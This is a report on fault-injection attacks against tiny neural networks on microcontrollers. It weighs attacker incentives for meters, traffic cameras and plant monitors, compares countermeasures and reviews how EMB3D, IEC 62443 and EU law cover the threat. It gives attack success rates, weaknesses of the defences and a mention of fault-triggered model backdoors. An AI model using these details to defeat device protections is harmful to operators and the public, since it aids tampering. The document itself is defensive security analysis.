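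These figures show that there is a market for tampering and that tampering takes a long time to discover, but none of them concerns fault injection or machine learning. The thieves presumably use much simpler methods.

Dividing the value of the stolen energy by 250,000 cases gives about £1,800 to £3,000 per case each year, a rough guide to what a thief could afford to spend. A typical household would save less, because the total includes businesses and cannabis farms. One customer could hardly justify a $4,000 electromagnetic set-up and weeks of expert preparation, but a group that sells tampering could spread the cost over many identical meters.

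Owners of other devices have different reasons to attack them. A car owner may want to unlock a paid function, and a competitor may buy a smart speaker to copy its model. Someone whose insurer rewards exercise may want to inflate their step count, although shaking the wearable would be easier than injecting faults. Copying a model takes only one successful attack on a workbench, while lowering a bill requires keeping the meter wrong for years without the supplier noticing.

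### A meter whose owner profits from a false reading

The owner has a reason to attack the model itself only if its output affects the bill. One example is a small camera fixed over the dial of a mechanical water meter, with a neural network on a microcontroller that reads the digits. Researchers have built such units. Suppose the unit sends the supplier one reading a month.

The attacker of a water meter is the customer, who wants a lower bill every month. They have unlimited access to the meter, know or can observe when it takes its reading, and may be able to buy a second one to practise on. But they don't have the model or the source code unless they can get past the chip's debug lock, and the amount they could save on water limits what they would spend on an attack.

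On the criteria for exposure, this is about as bad as a deployment can get. The design of the bill, however, makes a single fault almost worthless. The dial shows the total use since installation, so the supplier charges for the difference between two readings:

bill = price × (this month's reading − last month's reading)

Suppose the dial shows 1,000 cubic metres and the household uses 10 a month. A fault makes the unit report 1,002 instead of 1,010, so the customer pays for 2 cubic metres. If the next reading is a correct 1,020, the supplier charges for the other 18, and the customer has only delayed the payment.

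To save 8 cubic metres every month, the customer needs a new false reading each time, such as 1,004 instead of 1,020 one month and 1,006 instead of 1,030 the next. After a year, the dial shows 1,120 and the supplier's records show 1,024. One correct reading, or a technician's look at the dial, reveals the missing 96 cubic metres.

Wu and colleagues' success rate of 56.92% for producing a chosen digit is well short of what this requires. If the customer had one attempt a month and needed to change only one digit, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be

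0.5692¹² ≈ 1 in 860

The customer might improve these odds by making the unit read the dial again, but an unusual number of readings could attract attention.

If the network reads each digit correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five digits right in only 86% of readings, so an odd reading is weak evidence of an attack by the customer. But a supplier that gets one wrong reading in seven must already have some way to correct errors, such as rejecting a total that falls or asking for a photograph, and this may also counter an attack.

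The customer also has easier options, such as changing what the camera sees or interfering with the mechanical meter. If they do use a fault, the chip's debug lock is a better target than the neural network, because bypassing it may expose the key the unit uses to sign its readings. With that key, they could send any total without injecting another fault.

The greatest danger to the supplier is therefore an attack that someone else develops and sells, probably one that targets the unit's keys. The loss from one home would be small, and nobody is likely to be hurt.

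### An unattended camera that feeds an automatic decision

When a roadside camera detects a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane, the system closes the lane with an electronic sign, and no operator has to confirm the decision. If the camera classifies ten pictures a second and the system acts after 30 consecutive detections, the sign changes three seconds after a vehicle stops.

The attacker is a stranger who wants to disrupt traffic, either by closing an empty lane or by preventing a necessary warning. They are not allowed near the camera and may need a ladder to reach it. At night they might have several minutes before anyone asks what they are doing. They can buy the same camera and practise on it, but may not know which firmware the installed one runs. They need a portable pulse generator and a frame to hold its coil.

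The rule of 30 detections protects very well against a false closure. If each pulse has a 13% chance of causing a wrong answer, 30 wrong answers in a row are practically impossible.

Preventing a warning looks much easier because a single wrong answer resets the count. If 13% of the pictures are wrong, the chance that any given run of 30 is correct is only 0.87³⁰, or 1.5%. But the system keeps trying for as long as the vehicle is there. The average number of pictures until 30 consecutive detections is

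(1/0.87³⁰ − 1) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 494

At ten pictures a second, that is 49 seconds. The attacker would delay the warning by about three quarters of a minute on average, but only if they were injecting faults when a vehicle stopped. A rule that acted on 20 detections out of 30 pictures would almost remove the delay, because the model would still get about 26 of every 30 pictures right.

These numbers assume that each error affects only one picture. Damage to the loaded weights would be worse, because it could last until someone reloaded the model, as on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. The attacker could then leave before a vehicle stopped. The damage might last for weeks, unless the model also counted traffic and an operator noticed that a busy road seemed to be empty.

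As with the camera at the gate, covering the lens would be easier than injecting a fault. The main reason to prefer a fault is that the camera would still appear to work. A vandal has little use for that, so the likely attacker is someone more patient, with a particular reason to suppress the warning.

The consequences of the same attack on the same camera depend on the road. On a straight road in daylight, drivers can usually see a stopped car without the sign. If the car is just beyond a bend, the missing warning could contribute to a serious crash.

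### A vibration monitor in a guarded plant

The last device is a battery-powered sensor bolted to a large pump inside a fenced plant. Every hour, it records the pump's vibration, and a small model classifies the pattern as healthy or failing. An alarm goes to a technician, who inspects the pump before anyone stops it.

A stranger would have to get past the fence, the guards and the staff to place a coil near the sensor. The realistic attacker is an employee or contractor who wants to hide a developing fault so that the pump breaks down. This person may have hours of unsupervised access and can probably identify the sensor from its label or maintenance documents. They would still need fault injection equipment, the skill to use it and a reason to risk bringing it into the plant.

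The technician can catch a false alarm caused by a fault, though the plant loses an hour of work while they inspect a healthy pump. They can't catch a real alarm that a fault suppresses, because no alarm reaches them to review.

The attacker has to hide the damage for as long as it takes to develop. If that is four weeks, the monitor takes 672 readings, and disturbing one of them would achieve nothing. The attacker would have to leave the equipment attached or cause a fault that persists, such as an error in a copy of the weights in SRAM. The error would also have to make the model answer "healthy" every time. A model damaged at random might answer "failing" instead, which would bring the technician within the hour.

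An unusual silence can itself be a warning. Suppose that a working monitor raises an average of one false alarm a week, at random times. The chance of four weeks without any alarm would be

e⁻⁴ ≈ 1.8%

A technician who kept a record of alarms could reasonably test the sensor after a month without one. But a better model raises fewer false alarms, so a quiet month is weaker evidence of a fault. If the model raised one false alarm a year, four weeks without an alarm would be normal.

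A contractor who can reach the sensor can also reach the pump. Loosening the sensor, changing an alarm limit or damaging the machine directly would be easier than injecting a fault, though an investigator might find evidence of these attacks more easily. The exposure is therefore low, but a missed alarm could cost the plant weeks of production and, in some plants, endanger people. The harm depends largely on whether a separate protective system stops the pump when it starts to fail.

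### When exposure and consequence point in opposite directions

The water meter is far more exposed than the vibration monitor, but a wrong answer from the monitor can do far more harm. A simple estimate combines the two:

expected annual loss = chance of a successful attack in a year × loss per attack

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Device | Chance of a successful attack in a year | Loss per attack | Expected annual loss per device |
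|---|---|---|---|
| Water meter | 1 in 10,000 | £500 | 5p |
| Vibration monitor | 1 in 1,000,000 | £5 million | £5 |

The monitor is a hundred times less likely than the meter to suffer a successful attack, but its expected loss is a hundred times larger. A supplier with a million of these meters would still lose £50,000 a year, the same as the expected loss from 10,000 monitors. The supplier can treat that as a steady cost and watch for an increase. A plant manager is unlikely ever to see an attack, so can't use past losses to decide how much to spend on protection. Neither can decide this from how easily a pulse disturbs the chip, since both devices could use the same chip.

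## Which protections work on devices this small?

The water meter and the vibration monitor need different protection. A developer can choose a chip with built-in detectors, add checks to the program, improve the case or compare the model's answer with another source. Developers can defend against a few well-studied attacks, such as the one on softmax, but general protection needs more resources than many small devices can spare. Huckelberry and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about those few attacks when they suggest that developers can do little against fault injection except choose a robust microcontroller.

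Memory is often the tightest limit. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a keyword-recognition model that uses 216 KB of a device's 320 KB of SRAM and 687 KB of its 1 MB of flash, so a second copy would not fit. Whether there is time to repeat a computation depends on how often the model runs. A camera that spends 30 milliseconds on each of ten pictures a second has time to process each picture twice but not ten times. A monitor that classifies one vibration pattern an hour could easily repeat each classification ten times.

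### Detectors and error correction inside the chip

A voltage detector interrupts the program if the chip's supply voltage drops below a threshold, and the program can then clear the memory. STMicroelectronics builds such a detector into its microcontrollers, and Huckelberry and colleagues consider it reasonably robust against voltage glitches. The detector does not cover lasers or electromagnetic pulses, and a very sensitive setting might stop the device whenever a nearby motor starts. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) says more generally that each hardware protection covers only a particular injection method. Ledger Donjon's laser attack on the RP2350 succeeded with the chip's glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity.

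Error-correcting memory needs about 22% more cells in a common scheme that adds 7 bits to every 32-bit word. It can repair one wrong bit per word, so it should work well against the attack by Rakin and colleagues, whose 13 chosen bit flips would probably fall in 13 different words.

Error correction is much weaker against a broad pulse. In the SRAM experiment, the pulse often set every bit in a byte to one. A random byte contains four zeros on average, so the word containing it would have about four wrong bits, and the memory might miss the error or correct the wrong bit. With so many damaged words, some would probably still trigger an alarm. Huckelberry and colleagues note that STMicroelectronics calls error correction a safety feature and a "complementary protection" against faults. Error correction also protects only stored data, so it can't detect when the processor calculates an activation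 incorrectly.

*An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* presents a custom chip with lightweight cryptographic checks that detect errors in the model, as well as clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses. These checks are built into the hardware, so a developer cannot add them to a microcontroller that is already on the market.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a single flipped bit, and adds no overhead on the many small devices that already do it. Developers should keep the format but not rely on it, because a broad pulse still ruined the smallest 8-bit network in *The Weight of a Bit*, and the format does not protect against skipped instructions.

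### Checksums over stored weights

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from all the weights and compares with a stored correct value. A 32-bit checksum takes up four bytes and misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases. The main drawback is the time it takes to read every weight. Reading the flower classifier's 215 KiB would take about 22 milliseconds at an assumed 10 MB per second.

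If a program checks its weights only at start-up, a later error can go undetected until the next restart, which may be months away. Suppose the program checks the weights in flash, copies them to SRAM and begins to classify pictures. If a pulse then changes the SRAM copy, even repeated checks of the flash would miss the error. They would also miss the laser attack by Dumont and colleagues, which changed values only while the processor read them for a classification.

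The program can instead check the copy in SRAM a little at a time. Checking a hundredth of the weights after each picture adds about 0.2 milliseconds, or less than 1% of the classification time. At ten pictures a second, the program would find a damaged weight within about ten seconds. This check can't find wrong activations, because their correct values change with every picture.

Some accelerators may not let the program read the weights back. In that case, the program can check for faults by classifying a stored test picture with a known label. In the 2026 experiment on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, the worst faults reduced accuracy to below 5%, so a single test picture would usually expose them. Each test requires one extra classification, and the picture takes up storage space.

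A plain checksum does not stop deliberate tampering, since someone who replaces the model can replace the checksum too. A digital signature prevents this, but it only confirms who supplied the file, so a model with a LATCH backdoor built in by its supplier would pass both checks.

### Running the model twice

A device can classify each picture twice and accept the answer only if both runs agree. This takes about twice the time and energy but little extra memory, because the program needs to keep only the first answer. If each fault succeeds 13% of the time and always produces the same wrong answer, both runs are wrong in

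0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 1.7%

of cases. The runs disagree in another 23%, which alerts the device.

Checking a result by running the model twice is almost worthless against LATCH's best voltage glitches. They succeed 99.9% of the time, so both runs are wrong 99.8% of the time if the attacker can time the second glitch as well as the first. A random delay between the runs would make that timing harder. The check also fails if the weights are damaged, because both runs use the same weights.

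With three separate copies of the model, two could outvote a damaged one. *NAPER* (2025), a paper on protecting networks in real-time systems, points out that each copy must then be smaller to fit, which lowers its accuracy. Stopping to repair the model whenever an error appears can make the device miss a deadline, which matters for a drone in flight but hardly matters for an hourly vibration reading.

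### Randomised self-reduction

A program can also repeat an operation on different numbers that should lead to the same result. Randomised self-reduction uses this idea by replacing an operation on the real input with operations on randomised inputs and then combining the results. Ferhat Erata and colleagues believe their paper, *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, was the first to use it against physical attacks.

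For copying a number x, the method uses a random number r and the identity

x = (x + r) − r

Suppose x is 73. The program loads x, adds 20 and subtracts 20. It then loads x again, adds 51 and subtracts 51. Both results should be 73. If a fault turns the first loaded value into 0, the results are 0 and 73, and the program reports an error.

The random numbers can help when an attacker disturbs both calculations in the same way. If two faults set both sums to 0, the results are −20 and −51, which still differ. But if the faults set both loaded values to 0, both results are 0 and the check passes.

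Hommes and colleagues tested this protection in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. They applied it to the step that copies the input picture, and also made the program read back each byte after storing it. They fired 500 electromagnetic pulses at a moment they had already studied. The program flagged a fault in 21.4% of the attempts, and none succeeded. Without the protection, 34.3% of attempts on this step had succeeded.

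None of the 500 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate under these conditions is probably below 0.6%. The flags are also useful as evidence of an attack, because if they occur at random, an attacker has only a 9% chance of making ten attempts without triggering one.

The protection assumes that a fault affects only one of the two calculations. An attacker could defeat it by causing the same wrong result in both, or by corrupting one result and skipping the comparison. Hommes and colleagues could not test this because their pulse generator recharged too slowly to deliver two strong pulses in such quick succession, but they mention a faster commercial generator. The method also can't detect a number that was already wrong in memory, because both calculations load it from there.

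Protecting a multiplication is more expensive. For the operation a × b + c, the identity is

a × b + c = [(a + r) × b + c] − r × b

The program evaluates the right-hand side twice, with different random numbers, and compares the results. Hommes and colleagues found that this takes ten instructions instead of one and uses eight registers (the processor's fastest storage) instead of four. Since a network consists mostly of multiplications, the flower classifier might need close to 300 milliseconds per picture instead of 30. They examined this version only in simulation, where it failed to detect eight different pairs of skipped instructions.

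In *Fault Injection Attacks and Countermeasures on TinyML Algorithms* (IEEE HOST, 2026), Etim, Nampally, Erata and colleagues developed versions for the sigmoid, matrix multiplication and convolution. A developer could save time by protecting only some layers, but an attacker who knows which layers are protected can target the others.

### Cheaper checks on the calculation

Some checks need only a little extra arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (2, 1) and (3, −1), and its inputs are 4 and 5. The outputs before the activation function are 13 and 7, which add up to 20. The developer can add the two neurons' weights together in advance to get (5, 0), and applying these to the same inputs also gives 20. If a skipped instruction changes the 13 to 8, the outputs add up to 15 instead of 20, and the program detects the error.

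For a layer with 24 neurons, this check adds about one neuron's worth of multiplications, or 4%. It also detects many changed weights, as long as the stored totals are intact. It misses wrong inputs, faults in the activation function and errors that cancel each other out. Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues worked on low-cost checks for microcontrollers in devices such as small drones (*Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*). They designed these checks for accidental errors, which are less likely to cancel out than errors an attacker has chosen.

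Activation functions have identities of their own. For the sigmoid, the values for x and −x always add up to 1:

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) + 1 / (1 + eˣ) = 1

*MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical identities to check activation functions throughout a classification. For example, a sigmoid's outputs for x and −x should sum to 1. If a fault removes the minus sign from the sigmoid's exponent and turns 0.9 into 0.1, a separate calculation for −x still gives 0.1, and the sum of 0.2 reveals the error. The method added less than 1% to the clock cycles on an 8-bit microcontroller and detected nearly all errors in simulation. It does not check the weights, which need separate protection.

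A program can also check that it has completed every step. Huckelberry and colleagues describe adding a different prime number to a counter at each step. If three steps add 3, 7 and 11, the total should be 21, and skipping the second leaves 14. The check adds very little running time but is tedious to write, and it doesn't detect whether a step used the wrong numbers.

### Why softmax can add up to one and still be wrong

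The softmax attack ends the first loop early, leaving its counter below the number of classes. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a version of softmax that checks the counters of both loops for this error. It also checks that the confidence values add up to 1, but this second check works only if the program calculates them differently from usual.

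Suppose the exponentials for three classes are 2, 6 and 2. They total 10, so the confidence values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If a fault ends the first loop after one class, the stored exponentials are 2, 0 and 0, which total 2, so the confidence values become 1, 0 and 0. These still add up to 1 even though the answer is wrong, because the program divided the faulty values by their own sum.

The protected version calculates the exponentials again for the division. It gets 2/2, 6/2 and 2/2, which add up to 5 instead of 1 and reveal the fault. This takes one extra exponential per class, or five for the flower classifier. The published algorithm requires a sum of exactly 1, but a product should allow a small margin so that rounding does not stop it.

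The preprint's experiments tested four digit-recognition networks on a Cortex-M4 under clock and voltage glitches. The protected program detected every fault and stopped the device. Lee and colleagues also report that checks on softmax and the sigmoid effectively prevented misclassification under clock glitches. These checks are light enough to run on almost any device that uses the functions.

Checks on softmax do not protect the layers before it. If a fault changes the scores before they reach softmax, softmax can process the wrong scores correctly and pass every check. An attacker may also be able to skip the check with another fault. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) used several voltage glitches to defeat the glitch protections of microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, a feature that separates trusted software from the rest.

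### Cases, seals and tamper switches

A locked case uses no processor time or memory. It makes an attacker spend longer at the device, and a seal lets the next inspector see that someone has opened it. Space inside the case also helps because a coil's field weakens quickly with distance, but Delarea and Oren still caused faults from 1.1 cm away. A metal shield can weaken the coil's pulse further, but the device may need openings for its camera, antenna and cables.

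A seal helps only once someone looks at it, but a switch that detects an open case can respond immediately, as long as the device has power. Huckelberry and colleagues leave open whether the best response is to erase data, switch off or restart. Erasing the keys would suit a payment terminal, but on a remote sensor a false alarm would mean sending a technician. An attacker who only wants to disable a device could also set off the switch.

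None of this stops a malicious replacement part that a technician fits inside the case.

### A second sensor or a physical limit

An induction loop under the road can detect a stopped vehicle without a camera. If the sign lights up when either sensor detects one, an attacker has to defeat both to suppress the warning. However, the loop has to be installed, and false alarms become more frequent because an error in either sensor can trigger one. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms rarer but a warning easier to suppress.

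A fixed limit on sensor readings is a cheaper protection. On a pump, a separate circuit could raise an alarm whenever vibration exceeds a set level, whatever the model reports. It would miss early faults that stay below that level, and catching those is the main reason to use a model. A water supplier can reject a reading that falls or rises faster than the pipe allows, but this won't catch a customer who lowers each reading slightly.

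For most owners, an independent check is probably a better investment than complex protection inside the chip. It can also reveal a covered lens, interference on a cable or an ordinary model error, all of which are more likely than a fault attack.

### Which protections researchers have tested with real faults

| Protection | Test | Main limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised copying | Electromagnetic pulses | One pulse per attempt, at one moment |
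| Randomised multiplication | Simulation | No physical faults |
| Softmax counters and sum | Clock and voltage glitches | Digits only, and a known attack |
| Identities for activation functions | Simulation | No physical faults |

Simulation is a weaker test because real pulses do not always behave like a clean instruction skip, as the ReLU experiment by Gaine and colleagues showed. Baroffio, López and colleagues therefore used a laser and alpha particles to test protection that a compiler adds to a program (*Laser and Radiation Testing of Compiler-based Protection for Multi-Bit Upsets*). They note that recent work on such methods had created the errors with debuggers and other software.

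Even a physical test gives little evidence of how well a protection works against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. For example, the 500 pulses on the randomised copy do not show how well it would resist someone who searched for a new position and moment after every failure.

### Matching the protection to the attacker

A passer-by has a few minutes and perhaps a cheap pulse generator. Breier and Hou estimate that injection equipment for an attacker with physical access often costs less than $1,000, so price alone will not deter them. A locked case, a rule that requires several matching answers and a continuous check of the weights should be enough for most devices. If a wrong answer could injure someone, the system also needs an independent sensor.

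A dishonest owner has unlimited time with the device, so the best checks are outside it. An electricity supplier can measure the energy entering a street and compare it with the total recorded by the meters there. If 500 kWh enter in a day, the meters record 470 kWh and the cables normally lose 10 kWh, then 20 kWh are missing. This comparison can detect theft by any method, but it doesn't identify the home responsible.

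None of these outside checks stop someone who buys a device to copy its model. The most important protection against this is a debug lock. The developer can also make the device report only a label, at no extra cost. The methods described earlier for extracting a neural network rely on its confidence values, so withholding them makes copying harder, though a thief can still train a copy on the labels.

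A well-funded laboratory can open the chip, combine several faults and spend weeks looking for a gap in the protections. None of those described here would reliably stop it from attacking a device it owns. The maker can limit the damage by giving each device its own keys, but the model would still be exposed.

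## How do standards and laws treat this threat?

Standards and laws partly determine whether a maker builds in any of these protections. Two EU laws impose duties broad enough to cover a fault in a running model. But the more detailed documents, which engineers use to decide what to protect and test, mostly describe hardware faults as a way to bypass secure boot and attacks on AI as coming through data and inputs.

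### How EMB3D sorts the threat

EMB3D is a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Hahn and colleagues describe three steps for using it. The user lists the device's properties, looks up the threats linked to each and judges which are relevant, then chooses from the suggested mitigations.

Two of the 81 entries in MITRE's *EMB3D™ Threats Enumeration* concern fault injection. MITRE links TID-105, "control flow modification", to every device with a microprocessor, and TID-110, "data manipulation", to every device with DDR DRAM. The flower classifier's microcontroller has no DRAM, so only TID-105 applies to it. None of the 81 titles mentions machine learning, and none of MITRE's device properties covers a model or an accelerator. A camera that runs a neural network therefore gets the same two fault injection entries as one that only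 records video.

MITRE's *TID-105* describes an attacker with physical access who uses voltage, electromagnetic or optical faults to skip a firmware check or defeat read-out protection. MITRE adds that the attacker typically needs substantial testing to find settings that work. The entry does not discuss machine learning models, although skipping an instruction in a convolution loop also changes control flow.

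MITRE's *TID-110* covers only Rowhammer and similar attacks by malicious software on the device, a narrower scope than its title suggests. An electromagnetic pulse that corrupts weights in flash or SRAM also manipulates data, but it doesn't fit this description. It fits TID-105 slightly better, because that entry cites experiments by Moro and colleagues in which a pulse changed a value as the chip loaded it from flash. An engineer who read only the two titles could easily conclude that nobody can corrupt the weights on a microcontroller without DRAM.

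### How strong MITRE considers the evidence

EMB3D has four levels of evidence: theoretic, proof of concept, known exploitable weakness and observed adversarial technique. MITRE rates TID-105 as a known exploitable weakness and TID-110 as a proof of concept.

The rating for TID-105 is debatable. Hahn and colleagues reserve that level for weaknesses that attackers have exploited outside embedded devices, for example in phones or office computers. The main example in TID-105 is a voltage glitch that researchers used on the Nintendo Switch's processor, and the entry lists no specific vulnerability in a product. But the pay-television pirates used glitches in the field, which could justify the highest level.

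Faults in models would rank lower. Hahn and colleagues require a proof of concept to have a realistic target, use information that an attacker could obtain and make reasonable assumptions about the surroundings. The attacks on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 probably qualify, since the researchers disturbed a commercial product without knowing its internal layout. LATCH is closer to theoretic, because its faults sometimes failed and its tests relied on source code and on added trigger signals.

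### Four mitigations and none at the basic tier

MITRE also sorts mitigations into tiers. Foundational mitigations are already used on comparable embedded devices, intermediate ones are established in other sectors, and leading ones may exist only as a proof of concept. The table covers the mitigations in MITRE's *MID-062*, *MID-063*, *MID-066* and *MID-067*. The last column gives the matching control in IEC 62443-4-2, a standard for components of industrial control systems.

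| Mitigation | Tier | Control in IEC 62443-4-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detectors in hardware (MID-062) | Leading | None |
| Checks in software (MID-063) | Intermediate | None |
| Redundant processors and memory (MID-066) | Intermediate | None |
| Memory that resists Rowhammer (MID-067) | Intermediate | Software and information integrity |

Hahn and colleagues advise makers to start with foundational mitigations, so makers who follow that advice will address fault injection late, if at all. The tier assigned to hardware detectors also seems out of date, because STMicroelectronics and Raspberry Pi already sell microcontrollers with them. MITRE expects the tiers to change over time.

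Some of MITRE's advice would protect a model even though it wasn't written for one. MID-063 recommends checking that loops run to completion, which would catch the attacks that end softmax or a convolution loop early. EMB3D covers only mechanisms built into the device, so a second sensor or a fence would not count as a mitigation. Owners have to add those themselves, but they can use the catalogue when buying devices. Hahn and colleagues suggest that purchase contracts require a list of the device's properties and the mitigations for the threats that result from them.

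### What IEC 62443-4-2 requires

For embedded devices, the standard's requirement EDR 3.11 calls for mechanisms that resist and detect unauthorised physical access into the device. It applies from security level 2 of 4, which is meant to protect against deliberate attacks by simple means. From level 3, the device must also notify someone of the attempt. CIP, an open-source project that maintains Linux for industrial equipment, notes that EDR 3.11 needs hardware support and leaves the notification to the companies that use its software.

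The requirement is about getting into the device. A switch on the vibration monitor's case could detect a contractor who opens it to place a coil, but not a pulse strong enough to work through the closed case. Another requirement, on deterministic output, is that the device must go to a predetermined state if it can't operate normally. That helps when a fault crashes the processor, but not when the model keeps running and classifies a failing pump as healthy.

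The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. According to Hahn and colleagues, a match means that a mitigation is probably necessary to meet the intent of a control. So under MITRE's reading, a device can comply with IEC 62443-4-2 without any protection designed for glitches, lasers or electromagnetic pulses. This is a little inconsistent, because a pulse that flips bits in SRAM harms the integrity of information just as Rowhammer does in DRAM.

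CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) is a draft amendment meant to align the European version of the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It removes the separate chapter for embedded devices and places physical tamper resistance among the common requirements for all components. It also adds a full method for evaluating products.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. Manufacturers must assess each product's cybersecurity risks, considering where it will operate and how long people will use it, and then meet the essential requirements that apply. One requirement is to protect the integrity of programs, commands, and stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data. This wording covers faults in a model's weights,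 which are stored data, and in its activations, which are processed data.

The act sets stricter checks for some products:

| Class | Examples | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most connected sensors | The maker |
| Important, class I | Microcontrollers with security functions, smart door locks, home security cameras | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
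| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards and secure elements | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

The higher classes cover the kinds of chip that evaluators already test with faults and score by attack potential, but they apply to whoever sells the chip. The act does not require the maker of a roadside camera to buy a tamper-resistant chip, and using one does not move the camera into class II. The smart meter gateway is the communication unit of a metering system, so a camera unit that reads a water dial would normally stay in the default class.

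Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, mostly to products that reach the market after that date. A sensor installed this year could therefore stay in use for a decade without having to meet them, unless its maker substantially modifies it.

Much of the practical detail will come from standards that bodies such as CENELEC are still writing. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, listed both EMB3D fault entries in a working draft, EN 304 626, under hardware threats that software can mitigate. Aurora later moved the list out of the main text in *Move list of links to MITRE threats to Notes annex*, so it may end up as background reading rather than a requirement.

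### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest technical duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The roadside camera that closes a lane would probably qualify. A vibration monitor at a waterworks would qualify if it protected people or the plant from danger, but perhaps not if it only helped to schedule maintenance. A model that reads a meter for billing is unlikely to be a safety component, so the deployment most exposed to a dishonest owner has the lightest duties under the Act.

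Article 15 of the act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings. It gives technical redundancy and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The systems must also resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article does not include fault injection in its list of AI-specific threats, which covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

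These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts.

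A connected product that is a high-risk AI system generally counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. For the roadside camera, the maker's risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act would therefore largely determine what is done about deliberate faults, though the AI Act's separate robustness duty would still apply.

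### Government guidance on AI

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies warn about manipulated data, models and software, and about models that become less accurate as conditions change. They don't treat hardware faults as a separate risk. Their advice to keep people involved in decisions and to plan for the AI to fail would still help against such faults, because neither measure depends on why an output is wrong.

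*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer to covering this threat. It divides attacks on predictive models into evasion (misleading inputs), poisoning (tampering with training data or the model) and privacy attacks, which include model theft. It mentions hardware faults under theft, citing the use of Rowhammer to extract a neural network. A glitch that makes a running model misclassify a picture is hard to place in this taxonomy because it has the same result as evasion but leaves the input unchanged. LATCH is just as hard to place because its tampered model is a case of poisoning but its trigger is not in the data.

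### Whether there is a gap

Engineers who secure a small device are likely to work from hardware documents such as EMB3D, whose fault injection examples concern firmware and secrets. MITRE likewise lists bypassed secure boot, leaked information, changed program flow and disturbed security hardware as consequences of electromagnetic faults. Engineers who secure the model are likely to use AI documents, whose examples concern data and inputs. If the two teams divide the work this way, the effect of a pulse hitting the chip during a classification may go untested.

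The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act arguably cover fault injection already, because both state their duties in general terms so that legislators don't have to name every attack. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the integrity of processed data however an attacker changes it, and the AI Act explicitly mentions faults. A maker who ignored a foreseeable fault attack could not defend that decision by saying that a list of examples omitted it. General duties also let a maker decide, with reasons, that a cheap sensor doesn't need protection from an attack that is harder to carry out than unplugging it.

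That answer is convincing for attacks by strangers, where mainly checklists and tests are missing. It is weaker when the attacker is the owner. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against manipulation "not authorised by the user", and a customer who glitches a meter at home may well be its user. The Act's reporting duty has a similar limit, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if someone has used it without the system owner's permission. If a buyer injected faults into their own camera to copy its model, the attack would not meet that definition, even if the maker found out. A utility that owns the meters in its customers' homes has a stronger case, because it can argue that it never gave permission.

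The checklists would be easier to fix than the laws. MITRE could broaden TID-110 to cover any physical fault that changes stored or processed data, and add a device property for models. CENELEC's draft amendment already adds annexes for test modules and for matching threats to the Cyber Resilience Act, and these could include a test that disturbs the device while its model is running.
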